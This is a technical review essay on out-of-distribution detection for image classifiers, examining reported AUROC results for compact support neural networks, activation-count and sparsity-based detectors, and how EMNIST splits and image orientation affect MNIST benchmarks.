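| | CIFAR-10 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.719 | 0.739 | 0.783 | 0.762 | 0.786 |
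| | SVHN | 0.781 | 0.912 | 0.752 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.860 | 0.834 |
| | ImageNet | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.793 | 0.803 |
| | Average | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.737 | 0.768 | 0.804 | 0.805 | 0.808 |

For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the average AUROC is 0.804 for the CSNN and 0.766 for the CNN. The CSNN gains 0.033 on CIFAR-10 and 0.091 on SVHN, and loses 0.011 on ImageNet. SVHN accounts for about four fifths of the net gain, and without it the average gain would be 0.011 instead of 0.038. The CSNN is also almost five percentage points less accurate, misclassifying 30.89% of the CIFAR-100 test images compared with 26.18% for the CNN.

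The evidence for CSNN-F is much stronger, because it has a higher AUROC than the CNN on all three OOD datasets and makes fewer classification errors. SVHN still accounts for about two thirds of CSNN-F's total AUROC gain, but it also gains 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.027 on ImageNet.

The results for CIFAR-10 classifiers are less favourable. SNGP beats CSNN-F on every OOD dataset, and its test error is only 0.17 percentage points higher. Barbu and Mou acknowledge that ACET and SNGP have the best AUROC here, but later in the same discussion they say that their networks detect OOD data better, with ACET as the only exception.

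They also write that CSNN-F has the smallest test errors of all the non-ensemble methods. But on CIFAR-10 the CNN's error is 5.99% and CSNN-F's is 6.18%, and their own table prints the CNN's figure in bold as the best. In the dissertation, Mou correctly writes that CSNN-F has the smallest errors on two of the three datasets. The CIFAR-10 gap of 0.19 percentage points is only 19 images in 10,000, so it hardly weakens the argument that CSNN-F classifies about as well as an ordinary network.

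### The copied ACET figures

Barbu and Mou took the ACET column from the paper by Hein and colleagues and didn't train ACET themselves. Hein and colleagues also report results for ordinarily trained networks, which should be similar to the results for Barbu and Mou's CNN if the two experiments are comparable.

| Trained on | Measure or OOD set | Ordinary network (Hein and colleagues) | ACET (Hein and colleagues) | CNN (Barbu and Mou) |
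|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.883 | 0.912 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test error | 8.87% | 8.44% | 5.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.850 | 0.981 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-100 | Test error | 31.97% | 32.24% | 26.18% |

On EMNIST, the two ordinary networks differ by 0.100 in AUROC, more than the difference between ACET and any other method in Barbu and Mou's table. ACET improved on its own baseline by 0.029, yet in the combined table it looks far worse than no special training. The cause could be the network, the detection score or the choice of EMNIST images.

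Barbu and Mou describe ACET's high test errors as a tradeoff for its high AUROC. This does not hold for CIFAR-10, where ACET reduced the error from a baseline of 8.87% to 8.44%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the error by only 0.27 percentage points. Most of the gap in error between ACET and the other methods was already present in the baselines.

The ImageNet rows also use different images. Hein and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes, while Barbu and Mou describe their OOD set only as the ImageNet validation set. Overlap between the classes normally lowers the AUROC, so ACET probably had the easier test. The CIFAR-10 baselines are consistent with this. Hein and colleagues' baseline network is less accurate, and ImageNet is the only one of the three OOD datasets on which it has the higher AUROC.

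ACET's advantage on CIFAR-10 also comes from one dataset. ACET training raised the AUROC by 0.131 on SVHN and changed it by less than 0.005 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On SVHN, Hein and colleagues got 0.981 with ACET's adversarial search and 0.978 with plain noise training, which omits the search. The search made a large difference only on adversarial images, such as adversarial noise, where it raised the AUROC from 0.032 to 0.999.

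### How the settings were chosen

Barbu and Mou used a different selection rule for each group of methods. They tuned the CNN and the ensemble for the lowest test error. For DUQ, they tried all 42 combinations of six length scales and seven penalty strengths and kept the one with the best trade-off between test error and AUROC. For the CSNN, they took the largest α at which the test error was comparable to that of the other methods.

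The DUQ rule needs examples of the unfamiliar images to compute an AUROC, and a real user wouldn't have them. Researchers were already debating this practice in 2018. Hein and colleagues contrasted their tests with those of Liang, Li and Srikant, who used different settings for each OOD dataset, and those of Lee and colleagues, who used one of the test datasets during training. Zhang and colleagues later reserved separate OOD images for tuning. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had proposed tuning DUQ without OOD examples, and *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty methods, fixes the length scale at 0.1 and the penalty at 0.5.

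In this comparison the leak favours DUQ, so it can't explain DUQ's low AUROCs. Trouble with training is a likelier cause. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts to train DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network. The models became reasonable only after spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty, and even then their result of 88.7 out of 100 on SVHN had a spread of 6.3 points. Barbu and Mou may have had similar difficulties, since DUQ's error in their CIFAR-100 test was 31.60%.

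Choosing α by test error gives the CSNN an advantage on that measure, since the same images are used to select α and to report the final result. With 10,000 images and only one setting to choose, this advantage from luck should be small. The word "comparable" matters more, because the CSNN's error on CIFAR-100 is comparable to DUQ's and ACET's but well above the CNN's and SNGP's. For practical use, Barbu and Mou suggest the stricter rule of taking the largest α whose error on separate validation images is no higher than at α = 0. They didn't apply it here, and Mou explains that the looser rule was meant to improve the comparison with other methods.

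The reviewers' published comments, in the review record of Barbu and Mou's article, don't question the copied figures or the selection rules.

### Which differences exceed the noise

For an AUROC of A, with m ID images and n OOD images, Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error from the sampling of images is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn).

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random ID images both score higher than the same random OOD image, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random ID image scores higher than both of two random OOD images. For the CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, A is 0.86, and m and n are both 10,000.

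- A² = 0.7396, Q₁ = 0.7544 and Q₂ = 0.7953.
- The three terms in the brackets are 0.12, 148 and 557, which add up to about 705.
- Dividing by 100,000,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0027, or roughly 0.003.

The CSNN's AUROC on the same test is 0.865, which is 0.005 higher. Both networks were tested on the same images, so the errors in their AUROCs aren't independent. A sample with many CIFAR-100 pictures resembling CIFAR-10 classes lowers both AUROCs, and this shared error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.0027, or 0.0038, and a gap of 0.005 could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be only 0.0017, and the gap would be about three standard errors. Barbu and Mou don't report the correlation, but anyone with the scores for each image could estimate the uncertainty in the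 difference by repeatedly resampling the images and recomputing both AUROCs.

Barbu and Mou also report how much each AUROC varies with retraining, as a standard deviation over ten runs. For the CNN trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, it is 0.035, more than ten times the sampling error above. The average of the ten runs has a standard error of 0.035/√10, or about 0.011. Averaging does not reduce the error from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones.

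The CSNN's standard deviations are suspiciously small: 0.001 on all six CIFAR tests, including SVHN, where the CNN's are 0.035 and 0.012. The CSNN takes its features from an ordinary network, so starting each run from a newly trained one should produce some of the same variation. Perhaps all ten runs used the same convolutional layers and retrained only the last two layers. Mou describes training ten separate starting networks for a plot of errors, but doesn't say whether the AUROC table used them. If a single network supplied the features, part of the SVHN gain of 0.091 could be due to chance in how that network turned out, although the gain is 2.6 times the CNN's standard deviation, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

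The deviations beside the averages instead measure spread across the OOD datasets. The CSNN's CIFAR-100 average appears as 0.804 (0.050), where 0.050 is roughly the standard deviation of 0.783, 0.872 and 0.755, its AUROCs on the three datasets. These differ because some datasets are harder than others, so more training runs wouldn't shrink the 0.050. A reader who took it for the error of the average would wrongly conclude that the CSNN and the CNN are indistinguishable.

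### A network with several distance-based layers

In *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), Khanna, Ling and colleagues stacked several layers of RBF neurons, much as Barbu and Mou had proposed for compact support neurons. An RBF neuron's response falls towards zero with distance but never reaches it.

Stacking such layers creates a problem that a single layer doesn't have. During training, the network tends to place no centres near one of the classes, so the early layers map that class to zero and a later layer learns to treat zero as that class. Images far from all the training data also map to zero, so the network confidently assigns them to the same class. Khanna and colleagues prevent this by passing a number between 0 and 1 from layer to layer. If no neuron in a given layer responds strongly, this number falls close to 0. It multiplies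 all later responses, so a weak response in an early layer keeps the final output low. The repeated multiplication also shrinks the gradients, which makes deep versions hard to train. Their four-layer network reached an AUROC of 0.95 with MNIST as the ID set and Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set, compared with 0.998 for the CSNN.

For colour images they trained only a small RBF network on features from existing models and used version 1.5 of OpenOOD, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues. The next table gives near-OOD AUROCs for three detectors that use features from DINOv2, a large image model from Meta. RMDS is a post-hoc detector that compares an image's features with those of the training classes.

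| ID dataset | Top softmax probability | Multi-layer RBF network | RMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.839 | 0.892 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet | 0.678 | 0.788 | 0.838 |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the top softmax probability, which the RBF network beats on every test. But RMDS beats the RBF network in 14 of 16 comparisons across four ID datasets, near and far OOD sets, and two sources of features. Khanna and colleagues call the two detectors comparable in the main paper, but acknowledge in the supplement that RMDS does significantly better. Distance from the training data is evidently a useful signal in these features, but a classifier doesn't need RBF layers to use it.

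The supplement also reports an FPR@95 of 100% for the top softmax probability on nearly every test, compared with 18% for the RBF network on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. The 100% is probably due to tied scores. OpenOOD counts OOD images as the positives, so if the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 for more than 5% of them, catching 95% means rejecting every ID image too. The top softmax probability still separates the two groups fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.867 on the CIFAR-10 near-OOD test.

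## Counting active units in ordinary networks

Barbu and Mou built the CSNN so that unfamiliar images would produce zeros. Ordinary networks also produce many zeros, because a ReLU turns every negative input into zero. If unfamiliar images reliably produced more zeros than familiar ones, or reliably fewer, anyone with a trained classifier could detect them by counting zeros.

The active-unit count is the number of units in a chosen layer whose output for one image is above zero, whereas NZ is a percentage of images. The count ignores the size of the outputs, which researchers often measure by adding them up (the L1 norm). Two invented images, each passed through a layer of six units, show how much the count and the L1 norm can differ.

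| Image | Outputs | Active units | Units above 3 | Sum | Sum per active unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

The unfamiliar image activates more units, but all of them weakly. Real networks can behave similarly, so familiar images may have more or fewer active units than unfamiliar ones, depending on the threshold.

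### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on a classifier's logits work mainly because unfamiliar images lack familiar features, not because the network represents anything new in them. One unit might respond to wheels and another to wings. An unknown object activates fewer of the units that favour any class, so even its highest logit is low.

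One experiment trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other four as unknown. On average, about 10 units had outputs above 1 for images of the known classes, compared with 6 for images of the unknown classes. The count was higher for the known classes at every threshold except the lowest ones.

AUROC also depends on how widely the counts vary, so it can't be calculated from these averages alone. If the counts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, a gap of 4 between the averages would give an AUROC of 0.92, but with a standard deviation of 4 the same gap would give 0.76. Dietterich and Guyer report no AUROC for the count itself.

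Their main evidence comes from PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with the outlines of objects marked.

1. Train a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs, boats and trains, and hold out seven others as unknown.
2. Blur the object in each familiar test image, leave the background alone, and record how every unit's output changes.
3. Sort the units for each class by whether blurring lowers or raises their output, and by whether their weight for that class is positive or negative.
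4. For each unknown image, measure how far each group of units pulls the highest logit below the average for familiar images.

For the unknown image with the lowest top logit, the four groups together accounted for a drop of 7.5, of which 6.2 came from units that respond to the object and count in favour of the class. Across all 857 unknown images, that group accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

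A detector that relies on missing features will also reject familiar objects that are partly hidden. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC for separating them from unknown objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The detector can also accept an unknown object that closely resembles a training class and shares most of its features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

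Another of Dietterich and Guyer's tests is less convincing. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features vary in training. It uses every unit, including those that don't matter for the class, so they predicted that it would do worse than the top logit. It did on the CIFAR-10 split, with an AUROC of 0.597 against 0.883 for the top logit.

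But the Mahalanobis score has a more specific weakness, which is its sensitivity to the length of feature vectors. In an experiment in *Mahalanobis++* (2025), halving the length of the OOD feature vectors made the score accept every OOD image. Weak activations lower the top logit but can make the Mahalanobis score more favourable. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length removes much of the problem, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared 21 detectors on eight networks and found a Mahalanobis-type score best on six of them, in each case with this scaling. The poor result in 2022 is therefore better evidence about the effect of feature length than about the familiarity hypothesis.

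Unfamiliar images can also produce abnormally strong activations. *ReAct* (2021) traces some of these to batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input using averages and spreads recorded in training. Those values can be badly wrong for images from another source, causing some units to produce very large outputs. ReAct caps the outputs before computing a detection score.

### The feature norm and the inactive units

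The feature norm, one version of which is the sum of a layer's activations, tends to be larger for familiar images. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) explain why by constructing a cruder classifier from the same network. They replace each weight from the last hidden layer to a class with +1 or −1, according to its sign. A class's score is the total output of its +1 units minus the total output of its −1 units.

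Training pushes the −1 units of the correct class towards zero. If they all reach zero, nothing is subtracted from the score of the correct class, so it equals the sum of all the activations. The feature norm is then a confidence value, and it should be lower for unfamiliar images for the same reason that the top logit is.

During training, the network learns to switch certain units off for each class, but the norm does not capture this because a unit at zero adds nothing to the sum. Park and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the number of active units and call the result the negative-aware norm (NAN). It is the average output of the active units, shown in the last column of the six-unit example.

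*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses a score that has the same blind spot and can use an earlier part of the network. The method sets negative values to zero, takes the square root of the sum of squares in each channel (the outputs of one filter across the image), and averages the results over channels.

Dividing by the count greatly improved detection in Park and colleagues' main experiments. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUROC rose from 0.924 to 0.949 and the FPR@95 fell from 43% to 30%. For an ImageNet classifier, the AUROC rose from 0.580 to 0.923.

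Few researchers have tested the count on its own. The clearest test is in the supplement to the same paper, where Park and colleagues scored images by 1 divided by the count, so images that activated fewer units were rated as more familiar. They used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROCs.

| OOD images | Sum of activations | Count alone | NAN |
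|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 0.521 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.594 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.613 | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| Textures | 0.592 | 0.874 | 0.881 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.631 | 0.886 | 0.924 |
| Species | 0.594 | 0.796 | 0.801 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.680 | 0.568 | 0.697 |
| Average | 0.604 | 0.844 | 0.874 |

The count alone achieves most of NAN's performance here. More than half of the gap between the two methods' averages comes from ImageNet-O. Its images were selected because a ResNet-50 assigned them to a wrong class with high confidence, so they presumably switch units on and off much as familiar images do.

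Someone who assumed that familiar images activate more units would have reversed the score and got an average of 0.156. Park and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Dietterich and Guyer's, because Park and colleagues counted units above 0, while Dietterich and Guyer counted units above 1. A familiar image can have fewer active units in total but more units above 1.

The choice of layer also matters. For the network in the table, the count came from the hidden layer of a projection head, a small extra network that some training methods attach after the usual features. On the ordinary features of a ResNet-50, dividing by the count lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.863. Those features are averages over all positions in the image, so a feature is zero only if its channel is inactive everywhere. Such zeros are probably too rare to help much.

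Park and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The feature norm still separated the training images from OOD images, but not the CIFAR-10 test images. A researcher who used the training images as the ID set would have missed this failure.

### Which units are active

If one image activates only units 1 and 2 of a four-unit layer and another activates only units 3 and 4, their counts are the same. Their binary activation patterns, 1100 and 0011, have a Hamming distance of 4, which is the number of places in which they differ. A detector that compares patterns can therefore separate images with the same count.

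*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) groups training images by their activation patterns and records the range of values within each group. For a fully connected network, it groups the images of each class by Hamming distance. For a convolutional network, it uses the share of positions at which each channel is active, because an object that moves across the image activates the same channel at different positions.

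The method then records the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in every group. In a convolutional network, these quantities include the share of each channel's units that are active and the channel's smallest and largest values. A new image's anomaly score is the number of quantities that fall outside the ranges recorded for the best-fitting group in the predicted class.

A range has two ends, so this method doesn't have to assume whether familiar images produce more or less activity than unfamiliar ones. If a channel was active at between 10% and 30% of positions in training, the score rises by one whether the channel is active at 5% of positions in a new image or at 60%. However, a single odd training image can widen a range, so Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

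Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, instead measure how common each unit's state was in training. The state combines the unit's output with its influence on the classifier's decision, and a rare state makes the image more likely to be scored as out-of-distribution. They report that their detector beat 21 earlier methods on benchmarks with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the ID sets. But when Rozumnyi and colleagues tested it among 21 detectors, the Mahalanobis-type scores beat it on at least six of the eight networks.

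*A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) applies a similar idea to networks whose units send discrete pulses. The method counts the pulses from each unit and measures how far these counts are from the nearest typical pattern for the predicted class.

### Making a network sparse to improve another score

Several methods described in terms of sparsity remove weights or activations, then compute a detection score from what remains instead of using a count as the score. *DICE* (2021), short for directed sparsification, removes weights between the last hidden layer and the class outputs.

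1. Run the training images through the network. For each unit and class, multiply the unit's average output by its weight for the class. This is the unit's average contribution to that logit.
2. Keep the weights with the largest contributions, for example the top 10%, and set all others to zero.
3. Compute a new image's logits from the remaining weights.
4. Raise e to the power of each logit and add up the results. This is the denominator of the softmax, and a higher value means the image is more likely to be ID.

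The following invented example has one class and five units, and keeps the two largest contributions.

| Unit | Weight | Average output in training | Average contribution | Output for an unfamiliar image | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, all weights | | | 8.3 | | 6.8 |
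| Logit, units 1 and 2 only | | | 8 | | 3 |

The unfamiliar image gets much of its logit from units that normally matter little to the class. Removing their weights barely changes the logit of a typical training image, but it increases the gap between the two images' logits from 1.5 to 5. DICE's own explanation is that the removal makes the output vary less on OOD images.

The DICE paper reported large gains when the OOD images came from other datasets. Dietterich and Guyer tested DICE on unknown classes from the same dataset and found little or no improvement. On the CIFAR-10 split, DICE had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.883 for the top logit. DICE did better in only one of five comparisons, by 0.001. An unknown class from the same dataset may activate many of the units that DICE keeps, so DICE would have less to remove.

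*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH, which prunes activations instead of weights. It prunes them by size for each image and rescales the rest. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür et al. (2025) found that such methods work better on near-OOD images when restricted to the part of the activations decisive for classification.

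*Sparsity as a Key* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the summary features of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The autoencoder represents these features with a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. It is a top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the k strongest units. Every image therefore has the same number of active units, unless some of those k are zero, so the useful information has to be in which units are active and how strongly.

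### When more nonzero values mean less confidence

In a CSNN, an image with fewer nonzero outputs is less likely to be familiar. The opposite is true of a classifier that ends in sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give a class a probability of exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts the same number τ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero, where τ is set so that the results add up to 1.

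| Logits | τ | Probabilities | Nonzero classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.125, 0 | −0.125 | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |

For the second row, assume that two classes stay above zero. Their logits add up to 1.6, so 1.6 − 2τ = 1 and τ = 0.3. The third logit is 0, which is below τ, so the assumption was right.

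The logits in the third row are a quarter of those in the first. If the output layer had no bias, an image that activated the same units a quarter as strongly would cause this change, and the number of classes with nonzero probability would rise from one to three. The last row shows the logits a CSNN would pass to sparsemax for an image outside every ball. That image has the fewest possible active hidden units and the most possible nonzero probabilities.

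The number of nonzero classes is still a crude measure. A prediction with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has three nonzero classes, while a far less confident one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has two. Sparsemax also discards the overall level of the logits, which the top-logit detector uses, so logits of 12, 10.5 and 10 give the same result as 2, 0.5 and 0.

The classes with nonzero probability have a precise interpretation in conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of labels that contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Sparsemax gives a class a nonzero probability exactly when the amounts by which higher logits exceed its own add up to less than 1. In the second row of the table, these totals are 0, 0.4 and 1.6, so only the first two classes have nonzero probability.

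Conformal prediction computes this total for the correct class of each image in a separate labelled sample. It then sets q so that about 95% of the totals are at most q, with a small correction for sample size. For a new image, the conformal set contains every class whose total is at most q. If q is above zero, dividing the logits by q before applying sparsemax gives the same set, except when a total exactly equals q.

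The 95% rate holds on average for new images from the same source as the labelled sample. It doesn't apply to an image of an unknown class, because no label in its set can be correct. Such an image may get a large set because its logits are close together, but it can also get a single label if it strongly resembles one training class.

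## MNIST digits against EMNIST letters and Fashion-MNIST

The CSNN got its highest AUROCs as a digit classifier, averaging 0.996 over EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and grey CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC of 0.992 on EMNIST is surprisingly high, given that some handwritten letters look just like digits. Whether the figure is plausible depends on which EMNIST images Barbu and Mou used and how their software loaded them.

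### Two datasets in MNIST's format

*EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) draws on NIST Special Database 19, the archive that contains MNIST's digits. The archive holds 814,255 characters that US Census employees and high-school students wrote on forms. Almost half are digits, and the rest are capital and lowercase letters. Each character is a black-and-white image 128 pixels square.

1. Blur the image slightly to soften the edges.
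2. Cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the character.
3. Centre the rectangle in a square as wide as its longer side, and add an empty border of 2 pixels.
4. Shrink the square to 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey.

MNIST's digits usually occupy a box of 20 by 20 pixels within the same size of frame as EMNIST's, so EMNIST characters tend to be larger. Cohen and colleagues found that identical networks classified EMNIST's digits more accurately than MNIST's, and they think the larger characters are the most likely reason. EMNIST's conversion process also removes differences in size between characters, so a lowercase o becomes as large as a capital O.

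Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built Fashion-MNIST from front-view thumbnails of 70,000 products from the online shop Zalando, with 7,000 in each of ten classes, and split them into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They left out white products, which had too little contrast with the background. They trimmed each picture's margins, shrank it until its longer side was 28 pixels, sharpened it, centred it in the frame and inverted its brightness so that the pale background became black, like MNIST's. They wanted a harder classification task that would run on any software written for MNIST. The shared format also makes the images convenient as OOD inputs for a digit classifier.

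Letters count as near-OOD for digits because they consist of the same kind of pen strokes, often by the same writers. Clothes are far-OOD because they differ in content and come from photographs. As expected, the ordinary digit classifier that Hein and colleagues trained was most confident on digits, less confident on letters and least confident on clothes. Its top probability averaged 99% on digits.

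| OOD images | Average top probability | AUROC | FPR@95 | FPR@95 after ACET training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 82% | 0.883 | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 65% | 0.972 | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Grey CIFAR-10 | 49% | 0.996 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

ACET, which trains the network to have low confidence on noise, nearly eliminated the errors on Fashion-MNIST but left most of those on EMNIST. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured like the training images.

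### Six versions of EMNIST

EMNIST consists of six datasets, called splits, each with its own training and test images. Only one contains no digits. The last column of the table gives the highest AUROC a detector trained on MNIST could reach if it scored EMNIST's digits like MNIST's and rejected every letter. This is the overlap ceiling, 1 − c/2, where c is the share of digits in the split.

| Split | Classes | Test images | Share of digits | AUROC ceiling |
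|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByClass | 62 | 116,323 | about 49% | 0.753 |
| ByMerge | 47 | 116,323 | about 49% | 0.753 |
| Balanced | 47 | 18,800 | 21% | 0.894 |
| Letters | 26 | 20,800 | 0% | 1.000 |
| Digits | 10 | 40,000 | 100% | 0.500 |
| MNIST | 10 | 10,000 | 100% | 0.500 |

ByClass keeps capitals and lowercase letters apart. ByMerge combines the two cases for 15 letters, such as C and O, whose two forms look alike. Balanced is a subset of ByMerge with the same number of images in each class.

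Depending on the split, "the EMNIST test set" could contain anything from no digits to only digits. Some of those digits may be MNIST training images converted differently, because MNIST is a subset of the same archive. PyTorch's *EMNIST* loader requires the user to name a split, but TensorFlow's *emnist* catalogue entry defaults to ByClass, so a researcher who accepted the default would label tens of thousands of digits as OOD.

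Published sizes for the Letters split also disagree. Cohen and colleagues describe 26 classes in their text, but their summary table lists 37 classes and 14,800 test images, as does TensorFlow's catalogue. The readme for the download, *The EMNIST Dataset* by Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, lists 145,600 characters in 26 equal classes. The copy on Hugging Face has 20,800 of them in its test set, or 800 per letter.

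### Letters that pass for digits

A handwritten O can be indistinguishable from a zero. If all 800 O's in the Letters split score like digits and the detector rejects every other letter, c is 1/26 and the AUROC ceiling is 1 − 1/52, or 0.981. If every I and L is also mistaken for a 1, the ceiling is 1 − 3/52, or 0.942.

The second case sets the ceiling too low, since the I and L classes each mix capitals with lowercase letters and a capital L doesn't look like a 1. If half of each class passes, the ceiling is 0.962. But other letters can also resemble digits. For example, Z can look like 2, S like 5, and lowercase g like 9. Cohen and colleagues found that the digit 1 and lowercase l and i accounted for a significant portion of their classifiers' errors, even on the full set of characters, where digits have their own classes.

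Barbu and Mou's table lists AUROCs of 0.983 for the ordinary CNN, 0.988 for DUQ and 0.992 for the CSNN, all above the ceiling for O alone. SNGP, at 0.978, is just below it. By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.992 allows c to be at most 2 × 0.008 = 1.6%, or 333 of the 20,800 letters. Fewer than half of the O's could then score like digits, even if the detector made no other mistakes. The 37-class version would raise the ceiling for O alone only slightly, to 0.986.

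Barbu and Mou name neither the split nor the orientation of the images, so any explanation is an inference.

They may have used a different split, but that would make the result harder to explain, because all the other splits contain digits and have ceilings of 0.894 or less.

Another possibility is that the network could tell EMNIST's O's from MNIST's zeros. The O's may be rounder, and they are probably larger because of how Cohen and colleagues converted the images. Barbu and Mou padded and randomly cropped the digits while training the convolutional layers, which moves a digit around the frame but doesn't enlarge it, so a large O could get a lower score than a typical zero. Part of the AUROC would then measure how well the network detects the conversion, a covariate shift, rather than how well it recognises letters.

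The MNIST split of EMNIST would be a good control because it contains only digits but uses the new conversion. A detector unaffected by the conversion would get an AUROC of about 0.5 with these digits as the OOD set, and a score well above 0.5 would show how large the conversion's effect is. Researchers could also avoid the difference in conversion by training on EMNIST's Digits split and testing against its Letters split, since both use the same conversion.

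### Letters lying on their side

A third possibility is that the letters were sideways. TensorFlow's catalogue warns that its EMNIST images, like the original files, are flipped horizontally and rotated 90° anticlockwise. Together, these operations transpose the image, swapping its rows and columns. PyTorch users have the same problem, and a comment in probml's notebook *emnist_viz_torch.ipynb* notes that the images need rotating. A researcher who never looks at the images could easily miss this, because the code runs normally and most sideways letters are unfamiliar to a digit classifier.

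Transposition removes some of the overlap with digits, but it also creates new overlap.

| Letter | Upright, it resembles | Transposed, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 0 |
| Lowercase l, or a capital I without serifs | 1 | A horizontal line |
| Z | 2 | A backwards N |
| Capital L | No digit | 7 |
| W | No digit | 3 |

The net effect on the AUROC is hard to predict without running the test. Transposition can't fully explain the 0.992, because a transposed O is still an O, although a tall one becomes wide. At least some of the O's must have scored lower than MNIST's digits, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the result.

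Orientation might also help explain why Hein and colleagues' ordinary network reached only 0.883 on EMNIST, while Barbu and Mou's reached 0.983. If EMNIST's digits score like MNIST's, Hein and colleagues can't have used the ByClass split, whose ceiling is 0.753. They are also unlikely to have used Balanced, since their ACET result of 0.912 exceeds that split's ceiling of 0.894. Upright images from the Letters split would fit both of Hein and colleagues' results. One group may have tested on upright letters and the other on sideways ones, but differences in training could also have produced the gap. Running one digit classifier on the Letters split in both orientations would show how much orientation matters.

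### Clothing and the last thousandth

On Fashion-MNIST, every method in the table of Barbu and Mou's results has an AUROC of at least 0.988, and ACET, DUQ and the CSNN share the top figure of 0.998. The 10,000 digits and 10,000 clothing images form 100 million pairs, so a difference of 0.001 in AUROC is 100,000 pairs. Ten clothing images that scored above every digit, or ten badly written digits that scored below every clothing image, would be enough to cause that difference.

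The digits may affect AUROC more than the clothes do. These classifiers misclassify about 50 of the 10,000 test digits, and misclassified images tend to get low scores. If each of those 50 scored below half of the clothing images, the detector would misorder 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 pairs, which would lower its AUROC by 0.0025. That is more than the 0.002 gap between the best methods and a perfect score. A detector could therefore move up the ranking by scoring a few ambiguous digits differently, without getting better at recognising clothes.

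The CSNN's AUROC of 0.998 and the CSNN-F's 0.997 are practically tied. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a sampling error of about 0.0003 for an AUROC of 0.998, Barbu and Mou report a standard deviation of 0.001 between training runs, and both scores are rounded to three decimals. The gap between these scores and the CNN's 0.989 is large enough to be real.

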